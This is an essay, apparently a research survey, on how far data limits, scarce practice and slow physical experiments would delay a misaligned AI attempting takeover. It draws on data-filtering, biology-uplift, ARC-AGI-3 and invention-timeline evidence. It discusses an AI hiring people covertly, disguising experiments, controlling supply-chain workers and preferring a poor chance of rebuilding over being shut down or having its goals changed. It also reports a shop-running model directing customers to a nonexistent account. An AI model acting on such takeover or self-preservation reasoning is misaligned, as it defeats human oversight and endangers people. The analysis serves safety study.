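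These results count against the hope that an AI can't learn what nobody wrote down. But the hidden facts in these tests were mostly familiar things under unfamiliar names. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is, and had to infer that Paris matched the distances. That is very different from discovering a fact about nature that no human knows. The training was also inefficient. Each hidden city came with 5,045 statements, while three accurate distances are enough to locate a point on a globe. However, the statements included some deliberate error, and the researchers weren't trying to keep the number down.

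Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. The models beat the baseline by only 20 percentage points when they had to add or subtract functions they had learned separately, and by 6 when they had to chain two functions together. The researchers thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. In later research on newer models, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts stated in earlier training to make inferences about examples they meet later. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) studies the same kind of reasoning alongside models' tendency to make things up. That tendency is the obvious danger in planning, because a model may fill a gap in its knowledge with a plausible guess and fail to distinguish the guess from fact.

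### Taking the text away

Researchers can test premise 1 directly by removing a subject from the training data and seeing what a model can still do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be misused. They wanted to make freely downloadable models safer, but their experiment also provides some of the clearest evidence available on where a model's factual knowledge comes from.

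The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A looser version used a second program in the final stage to restore documents that appeared harmless. Other text replaced what was removed, so every model trained on the same amount.

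The researchers then tested the models on the missing subject. The standard test has four options per question, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. The researchers observed no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to biology.

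The filtered models didn't rebuild the missing facts from the remaining text, even though it was more than 90% of the original. This limits how far the result about hidden cities can be generalized but doesn't overturn it, because these models were much smaller than GPT-4 and nobody had given them thousands of clues to the same fact. A larger model might recover more.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore by training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and they acknowledge that it is not a very large amount.

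Supplying the text in the model's input was much easier. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, had another model write a question about each, and gave the filtered models each question along with its abstract. The filtered models did well, as did the model that had trained on everything. So for a published fact, premise 1 holds because the model does need the data, but premise 3 fails because the model can get the data from the published text instead of from a real-world experiment.

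Each question in the open-book test was designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test measured whether a model could find an answer in front of it. Using a technique from a paper, or noticing that two papers contradict each other, is harder. O'Brien and colleagues offer some reassurance about human misuse, since anyone who can give the model a search tool could have used the tool without the model. That reassurance doesn't apply to a misaligned AI that does its own searching.

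Filtering may not work for everything a harmful plan would use. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes less robust. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies, which don't depend on exact knowledge. If so, a developer might be able to stop a model from learning a particular technique but would struggle to stop it from learning about lying, which appears in novels, court reports and office emails.

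### What people know but don't write down

Laboratory work is a standard example of tacit knowledge, because beginners traditionally learn it beside someone who can already do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could replace that person.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including videos, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that biosecurity experts consider relevant. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but nobody taught them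 the laboratory work. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the group with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The closest to significance was for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

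After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate disadvantage, no effect, and more than a doubling. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with higher completion counts on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped modestly, mostly with getting started.

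The headline figures do not prove that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that, by their own calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If access to these models had turned novices into competent technicians within eight weeks, more than four people out of 77 would have finished.

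Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video can show how a skilled person moves and what healthy cells look like. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, although the researchers had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Video had evidently captured some tacit knowledge that was never written down. The models often recommended the wrong materials for another task, and a novice may not have been able to recognize the mistake. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

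The trial is weaker evidence about a misaligned AI than about novices. It measured people taking advice, and people can ignore good advice or ask the wrong question. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. An AI directing the work would at least choose the questions itself. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial also left out some of the difficulty of a real project, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory from the first day and didn't have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

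A misaligned AI also wouldn't have to rely on novices. Karnofsky's copies could pay people who already had the skill, and the AI would then only need to recognise good work and manage the people doing it. Hiring would spare it years of apprenticeship, but every experienced technician it hired would be able to see that something was wrong with the project.

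## Learning an unfamiliar situation from few attempts

An AI will sometimes face a situation that no record describes and no hired expert has seen. It then has to learn by acting, and how long this delays it depends on how many attempts it needs. In 2022 both sides were guessing at that number. Researchers can now measure it in small artificial worlds, where the number has fallen faster than the designers of the best-known test expected.

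### The speed-limit thesis

In 2025 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another computer scientist, published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan gives a blunt version of its claim about learning in slides for the World Bank, where he says models have finished learning from the internet and now have to learn by doing.

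Narayanan's usual example is self-driving. Cars on real roads run into failures nobody foresaw, and developers use those failures to improve the software. He expects many other products to improve the same way, with each round of improvement having to wait until people use the latest version. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay, takes this to mean that every round of AI progress must wait until the previous round is in wide use. When Narayanan made his slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that on this view buying more chips can't speed up the process.

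Cotra and Narayanan discuss two sources of delay. Developers have to wait for the data, and people are reluctant to be the test subjects who supply it. Narayanan adds that errors do more harm in some jobs than in others. A reader can throw away a poor report from an AI research tool, but a shopping agent's mistake costs somebody money. He thinks this explains much of why agents did some jobs well in 2025 and others badly.

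Much of this slowness wouldn't apply to a misaligned AI. Cotra points out that regulators and cautious customers hold back products but don't constrain illegitimate uses in the same way. She also notes that replacing every worker takes as long as the most conservative industry takes to adopt AI, whereas a catastrophe could start in just one place. The thesis is therefore relevant to takeover mainly for its claims about learning and the consequences of errors. Errors are worse for a covert plan than for a product, because a mistake could expose the AI as well as waste its time.

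### Practising how to learn

Cotra replies that an AI might get better at learning new tasks by training on enough different games, programs and simulated tasks. As an illustration, she suggests it might then need 10,000 real examples instead of ten million.

She disputes the usual description of AI agents as capable but unreliable. She thinks they are unreliable because they lack one or two specific abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from little data. Once those abilities reach human level, developers might not have to collect data separately for each job, and many weaknesses could disappear at about the same time. The retry example from Sinha and colleagues' model of long tasks shows why this is plausible, since noticing a failure and trying once more raised a plan's chance of success from 36% to 95%.

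Collecting even 10,000 examples would take about 192 years if each took a week and they had to come one after another. A thousand copies of the AI working in parallel could collect them in ten weeks. This could work for an AI learning to be a good lawyer, because law firms have plenty of separate cases, but not for one attempting something unprecedented, because it would have too few separate situations to practise on. For example, there aren't 10,000 separate governments.

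Narayanan said that significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would too, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect high costs to last. He would also have changed his mind considerably if a general-purpose assistant that worked out of the box had appeared in 2025 or 2026. He also suggested testing whether a model could become fluent in a new language from a phrasebook. Cotra knew of an attempt in which the model hadn't become fluent.

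A search for good measurements of fast learning found few. Outsiders usually don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether it is learning something or already knew it.

### Learning to experiment from records

In-context learning, which uses information in the model's input without changing its weights, is the most obvious way for a current model to learn from a few attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it already needs few examples, but say it works only for a limited set of tasks.

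An older doubt is whether a model trained on records can learn from experiments at all. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that a system trained only on data could learn which things go together but never what would happen if it changed one of them. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small puzzles. Each puzzle had five variables, A to E, linked by hidden causal relationships that changed from puzzle to puzzle. The player ran five experiments, each time setting one variable and seeing how the others responded, and then had to make one particular variable as large as possible.

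During training, the learner only imitated recordings of an expert who tested every variable and then used the results. It ran no experiments of its own, and D did not affect E in any of the recordings. The researchers then gave it new puzzles in which E depended mostly on D. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

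Another version had ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered. The learner experimented on the right five even when that combination had never appeared in training.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The objects in its task differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features secretly determined the reward. The prompt's four worked examples covered only two of the three features. When the examples included explanations or written reasoning, Chinchilla could still work out when the third feature determined the reward.

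Pearl's argument doesn't rule out this kind of learning, because the recordings included experiments. Earlier work on imitation found that experts who already know the answer don't demonstrate how to search for it. The expert in these puzzles had to search, so the learner could copy how it did so. Models also train on scientific papers and programmers' debugging notes, which often show people finding things out.

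The learner still had to experiment in each new puzzle. When the researchers let it only observe, it could not work out the causes. The result counts against premise 1, that skill has to come from practice or data on the task itself, but the learner still needed a few attempts in the world, one experiment per variable, after a vast amount of easily obtained practice on similar puzzles. This is what Cotra hopes for, on a very small scale. Lampinen and colleagues caution that real causes are often far more numerous and can form loops, and that their learners had only a few possible experiments to choose from.

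### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a much broader test made up of 135 small games, each with several levels. Players aren't told the rules or the goal. They see a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell and, in some games, undo a move.

The designers tried to make existing knowledge useless. They left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and they avoided games that resembled existing ones. They also compared their own games with each other. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The 110 games they keep private are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

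Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished it on first encounter. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

A high score requires few actions. If a good human player needs *h* actions for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h* / *a*)², with a small bonus for beating the human. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight because they combine lessons from earlier levels. Exploratory actions count as much as actions that carry out a solution, but thinking between actions doesn't count. The score therefore measures *n*,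 the number of attempts, almost directly.

The best score in the paper was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper suggested that such models' reasoning ability was tied to their existing knowledge of a subject, which is roughly what critics of takeover scenarios would predict.

### Why early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from two slightly newer models, which both scored below 0.5%. The models usually identified what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should point the container and then pour to copy a picture.

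The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Pong or Frogger and wasted actions testing rules from those games. Past data can therefore hurt performance in a novel situation, because superficial similarities can lead a model to the wrong theory.

Sometimes a model finished a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while falsely believing that clicking teleported its character. It carried this belief into the second level and never recovered. An AI that successfully rehearsed part of a plan could make the same error, since success doesn't prove that the AI understood why it worked.

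### A fast rise, and two ways of counting it

The scores below are for private games. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
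| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The July result comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which tested the model at only one level of reasoning effort because time was short. Both September results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two September figures differ because of memory. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

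OpenAI found in July that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning between moves and summarising the game history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, without changing its weights. Previously, the model lost its reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time, and it gradually lost access to its oldest moves too.

Only the standard-harness figures are comparable over time, and they rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. News reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

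The higher figure, 99.9%, is more relevant for estimating how many attempts a misaligned AI would need, because the AI would presumably run with whatever memory its developer normally provides. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that general settings available to every customer are fair, unlike software made specially for the benchmark.

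With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games. It now observes that once a leading model understands a game, the model generally plays about as efficiently as a human. In its notes, Astra reduced each game to a few symbols and rules, which it used to plan several moves ahead.

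### Did the models learn to learn, or learn the genre?

The games were unfamiliar, but the format had been public since a preview competition in July 2025. A developer could have generated thousands of similar games and trained a model on them. The foundation believes developers trained models on tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of those benchmarks, the model used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

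The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence that Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 was narrow. The model improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on the genre, though his test couldn't show what Anthropic had trained on.

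Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. Ning agreed there was some broader gain.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released after the model's training data ended. The model could not have simply recalled the game from training, but it may have drawn on what it recalled of the game's well-known predecessor.

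Training on puzzle games would make these scores weaker evidence of general learning ability, but the critics' argument would still fail, because the training would have prepared the models for games they had never seen. It is unclear how far the skill transfers. So far there is evidence only of transfer from puzzle games to other puzzle games, while Cotra's argument depends on transfer from games to law firms.

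### Longer and messier work

METR's time horizons, the measurements behind the doubling times mentioned earlier, are based on tasks closer to ordinary work. METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, so a model with a ten-hour horizon hasn't necessarily worked for ten hours.

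A model's time horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher. In METR's first results, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If a single failure would ruin a plan, the relevant figure is the 80% horizon, or perhaps a 99% horizon, which would be shorter still.

By May 2026, METR had estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because few of its current tasks are that long. The horizons are strong evidence that models can do much longer tasks than they used to, but they don't separate learning from prior knowledge, since many software tasks resemble training data.

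Running a shop is a less controlled test. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude found suppliers for odd requests, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to employees who talked it into them and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

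In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools and fixed procedures mostly stopped losing money, though employees could still persuade them to consider bad deals. People had watched the first shop fail and changed the system in response, so this is a small example of Narayanan's loop. The employees also looked for the models' weaknesses, a challenge that players don't face in any ARC-AGI-3 game.

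Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. In the first results, from February 2025, the best models made a profit in most runs. But in some runs, every model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. These models are now old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can do. Those failures still show how one early mistake can spoil a long task whose individual steps are easy.

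Newer models have had trouble with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and Astra came later, but the failures occurred where Narayanan would expect them. An agent can find out whether its code works by running it, but it gets no such feedback from its environment when it answers a research question badly.

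None of these results passes the tests Narayanan set. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest because it demonstrates fast learning in unfamiliar environments, but its games aren't open-ended tasks. The shop and research cases are more like the tasks he had in mind, but the agents in them still needed people to catch their mistakes.

### From puzzles to plans

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence, and warns that its games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and clear endings. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) likewise uses the ARC tests to assess particular abilities, such as revising a belief after new evidence, rather than to define reasoning.

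The fixed rules greatly reduce *n*, because a player can learn what a key does from one press if it always does the same thing. People respond less consistently. As with the biased coins in *Connecting the Dots*, an AI might need more than a hundred trials to tell whether an offer persuades 70% or 80% of officials. Better reasoning can't remove that randomness, though background knowledge about the officials could reduce the number of trials.

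Also, nothing in the games changes while the player thinks, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level. In a real conflict, rivals keep acting, and a failed attempt may leave them better prepared for the next one.

In another respect, the games are harder than real situations, because their designers removed language and general knowledge, which language models have in abundance. A real unfamiliar situation usually comes with manuals, news reports and people who answer questions. An AI that can learn a wordless game in fewer moves than a person might need very few attempts to learn new software that has documentation.

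So the puzzle results probably carry over best to software and equipment that respond consistently and show the result at once. With these, it is no longer safe to assume that an AI would need more attempts than a human beginner. The results are much weaker evidence about negotiating with a government, where feedback may come months later and the other side may be lying.

An AI that needs fewer attempts than a person can still be delayed. Suppose a person would need ten attempts at some step and each takes a week. An AI that needed half as many would still take five weeks, and it could shorten that further only by making each attempt faster or by learning the same thing without an attempt.

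## Physical experiments and what reasoning can replace

Attempts are slowest when they require building something and testing whether it works. Sokolsky based his estimate of 30 years or more on how long such attempts took human inventors. His opponents reply that an AI could use reasoning to replace many of the experiments people needed, which would make the history of invention a poor guide.

### How long inventions took

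*Contra EY* begins with projects that went fast. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Sokolsky sets these aside because the engineers had decades of earlier work to build on. He thinks an AI attempting something without precedent would be more like the Wright brothers, so he looked at technologies that started with little earlier work. The last column below draws partly on his readers' objections.

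| Technology | Interval Sokolsky measures | Years | What the interval includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Start of the Wright brothers' work to mass production | 27 | 23 years after the first working aircraft |
| Submarine | Early prototype to a submarine that could sink a warship | 63 | Long periods with little pressure to improve it |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's theory of relativity to Hiroshima | 40 | 33 years before anyone discovered nuclear fission |
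| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis to mass production | 36 | Possibly years of waiting for a use |

Several readers complained that these intervals include years when hardly anybody was trying. Some inventions also had to wait for better materials, or for enough people to work on them. One reader noted that about 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, which shortens the 27-year interval to about 15. The atomic bomb is the worst fit, because nobody was trying to build one in 1905, and physicists had a working weapon less than seven years after they discovered fission in late 1938.

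Thirty years therefore overestimates how long determined engineers need. But the corrected figures are still long, and seven years would be plenty of time to react if people recognised the danger. The better argument for a short delay is that an AI would start from today's science, so fewer parts of its project would be new.

Sokolsky also cites economists who found that research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold after 1971, while chip density kept growing at the same rate. He infers that even an AGI would need ever more resources to make progress. However, the resource in that study is research effort, which a developer can multiply by running more copies of a model. The finding would suggest a more serious limit on the AI if the extra effort had to go into laboratories and machines, which are much harder to copy.

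### The time between attempts

Some of the best evidence in Sokolsky's post is a reader's comment on manufacturing that he added later. According to the commenter, no factory runs entirely without people. Even a highly automated one makes a specific set of products, and workers have to alter the machines before it can make anything else. They also bring in raw materials, move parts between production lines and test the results. Chips take about 14 to 24 weeks to get from raw material to finished product, even with all the specialised machinery in place.

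If each version of a chip depended on test results from the last, five versions would take 70 to 120 weeks. At that rate, thirty years is long enough for 65 to 111 versions. These lead times support a delay of a year or two for a hard design problem. They support a delay close to Sokolsky's figure only if the AI needs dozens of attempts in a row or has to build the factory first.

The commenter could imagine a superintelligence cutting the wait to ten weeks or even one. That would require faster machines, which somebody would have to design, build and install before the AI could benefit. Building more factories would produce more chips but wouldn't make the first one arrive sooner.

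Sokolsky's estimate of 30 years is for a bigger project, in which the AI stops depending on people altogether. He illustrates the difficulty with a pencil, which he says depends on tens of millions of people who cut timber, mine graphite, generate electricity and run ships. The computers an AI runs on need far more than a pencil does. If the AI got rid of humans before it could replace them, it would soon have no power or spare parts.

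One reader answered that making a handful of pencils doesn't take a pencil industry, so an AI that needed only a few specialised devices might get by with much less industry. Another doubted that dependence on people would restrain an AI that expected them to shut it down or change its goals, because it might prefer a poor chance of rebuilding the economy to no chance of getting what it wanted. An AI could also keep the supply chain and take control of the people who run it, which is more a political problem than an engineering one. The lead times are a serious obstacle to a takeover that dispenses with human workers, but a much smaller one if it keeps them.

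### A message from the stars

Another reader of *Contra EY* reduced the dispute to two questions, how much an AI learns about the world from each round of experiments and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky had already addressed the first in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star per second, and the pattern of bright and dim turns out to be a binary message. It stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Scientists spend ten years on it and conclude that it may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. When a second picture arrives, they start working out how the objects move, and after a few more they know a good deal about the physics of another universe. The senders live in that universe. They are slow and not very bright, and they are running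 the Earth as a simulation. In the senders' time, the humans take over their world within three days of the start of the conversation.

In Yudkowsky's comparison, the humans stand for the AI and the senders stand for us. He argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one.

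Experiment matters more in the story than the moral suggests. After years of analysis, the scientists still have two rival theories of the first picture, and further thought hasn't decided between them. The second picture does so within 128 bits, or about two minutes. Reasoning has narrowed the question enough that very little new data can answer it, but that data is still necessary.

### Counting hypotheses

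Yudkowsky relies on the limit that an ideal yes-or-no result can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability. We can use this limit to calculate how few results might be enough, but how long they take to collect depends on the kind of experiment available. Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 (2^20) equally likely hypotheses is true, and every experiment takes a week.

- If an experiment can check only one hypothesis at a time, the AI needs about half a million experiments on average. One after another, they would take 10,000 years.
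- If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, 20 are enough, and they take 20 weeks.
- If the AI can choose all 20 questions in advance, it can run them together and finish in a week. It would number the hypotheses in binary, and each experiment would reveal one digit of the true hypothesis's number.

All three cases involve the same ignorance and the same intelligence, but the delay ranges from one week to 10,000 years. Whether an efficient experiment is possible depends on the subject being studied, and an AI can't change that just by thinking faster.

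A measurement with many possible results can provide more information than a yes-or-no test. An instrument that reliably distinguishes 1,024 levels gives up to 10 bits per reading, so two readings could replace the 20 experiments. A single photograph can hold millions of bits, far more than the 20 needed to pick one theory from a list of a million.

Real measurements fall short of these limits. If a yes-or-no test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it provides at most about 0.53 bits, and the AI needs at least 38 tests instead of 20. It's worse if the true hypothesis isn't on the list, because the tests may pick out the most plausible of a million false ones. Yudkowsky himself also points out in the story's commentary that an observation provides no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

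### What an apple doesn't show

The fullest reply to the webcam claim comes from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He accepts that an AI would learn an enormous amount from the first few frames, such as that there are solid objects and that they move in three dimensions. But he argues that it would soon learn much less from each new frame. Once the AI has worked out that apples accelerate steadily downwards, it learns almost nothing new from the two-thousandth frame.

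Too many theories fit the observations. All masses attract each other under Newton's law, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the law. The downward motion could come from a force exerted by the ground, or the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to believe in an object far outside the picture and about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple.

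More footage wouldn't help much, because two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of only about 3 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect his argument.) He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force billions of times greater. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed a deliberate experiment with a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the air.

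titotal also reveals that the photographs of an apple and of grass in his post are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

titotal overstates Yudkowsky's claim by taking it to mean that the AI would think general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have the theory in mind. An AI might invent the equations while exploring possible geometries, as mathematicians did before Einstein, and still have no reason to rely on them. A real-world plan depends on whether the AI has reason to rely on the theory, and titotal is right about that. He adds, however, that no real AGI would have to work from a few frames of video, and that an AI could learn much faster than people from the same experiments.

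### Getting more out of each experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument no longer depends on the apple example. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online resources for their book, concedes that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, only 2.5 times faster overall, and even instant travel couldn't cut it below the hour spent in the shop.

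The resources give several ways an AI could spend less time on physical experiments. It could look for the answer in old data, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run at the same time. It could also combine several tests in one complicated experiment and use its greater reasoning ability to untangle the results. If the apparatus itself was slow, the AI could design something faster. In some cases it could skip the test by building a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was true.

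Human researchers already do all of these things, so none of them is far-fetched. Engineers can't quickly fix and relaunch a space probe the way programmers fix and rerun software, so they spend a long time getting the design right. They also include as many instruments as they can and make the equipment flexible enough to run experiments nobody had thought of at launch.

The Human Genome Project is a less convincing example. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, and clever people working on the bottleneck finished it two years early, saving 13% of the planned time. The pace of the last two years is stronger evidence, because improved methods and equipment allowed the project to map most of the genome in that period. But people had to spend the earlier years developing those tools, and an AI working on an unfamiliar problem might have to do the same.

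Einstein is the favourite example on this side. According to the resources, scientists waited eight years for the 1919 solar eclipse to test general relativity on new data (though Einstein only completed the theory in late 1915), but careful thinkers didn't need to wait. The theory already explained a small oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't. This is a fair point about how much old data can settle. But the oddity amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century, and Einstein could check his theory against it only because astronomers had already measured Mercury's position through telescopes for a very long time.

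Knowing the answer also makes it easy to overestimate what reasoning could have achieved. A comment under *Contra EY* notes that almost every software failure looks, in hindsight, like one that a clever enough person could have avoided. Yet people still can't write large programs without a lot of trial and error, even though they designed the computers and know the rules exactly.

These methods reduce the number of rounds more easily than the length of each round. In the counting example, better questions cut the time from 10,000 years to 20 weeks, and asking them all at once cut it to one week. To get below a week, the AI would have to change the apparatus. A good estimate of the delay therefore depends on identifying the slowest unavoidable step, which is different for a chip, a drug and a power station.

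### The dispute over nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's example of a sudden takeover involves molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building tiny machines molecule by molecule. If such machines could copy themselves, they might replace human industry and end the AI's dependence on people. His critics think such an invention would need years of experiments.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a forum post, argues most directly that an AI would need physical experiments to build nanomachines. Its author grants that an AI could learn from much less data than people do, but says it would still need some. An experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already studied every component and can predict its behaviour. Nobody has similarly well-understood parts for a new kind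 of nanomachine, so the AI would need good laboratories to make prototypes and report in detail how they failed. It also couldn't easily disguise this work as unrelated experiments, because those wouldn't reveal the facts it lacked about nanomachines.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that in 2008 people had told him a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He had expected it to manage only specially chosen proteins that fold in predictable ways. AlphaFold, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, then predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general, so anyone who used the critics' style of argument in 2008 would have been badly wrong.

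AlphaFold's success should make people less confident when they call a scientific problem too hard for AI. But AlphaFold still depended on experiments, because it learned from a database of protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Yudkowsky mentions this database in his own description of the system. AlphaFold is good evidence that an AI can extend a large body of measurements to new cases of the same kind. No such body of measurements exists for nanomachines, and according to the post, somebody would have to create one.

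A better reply is that an AI doesn't have to solve the hardest version of a problem. One commenter under the post quotes Eric Drexler, the engineer whose writings made nanotechnology famous, on how engineers deal with ignorance by choosing materials with known properties and adding a margin of safety for the rest. Engineers look up the strength of a particular steel in a table, or pull on a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an unsigned online FAQ, extends the idea to choosing a project, arguing that an AI could compare many possible technologies and pursue whichever one needed the fewest experiments.

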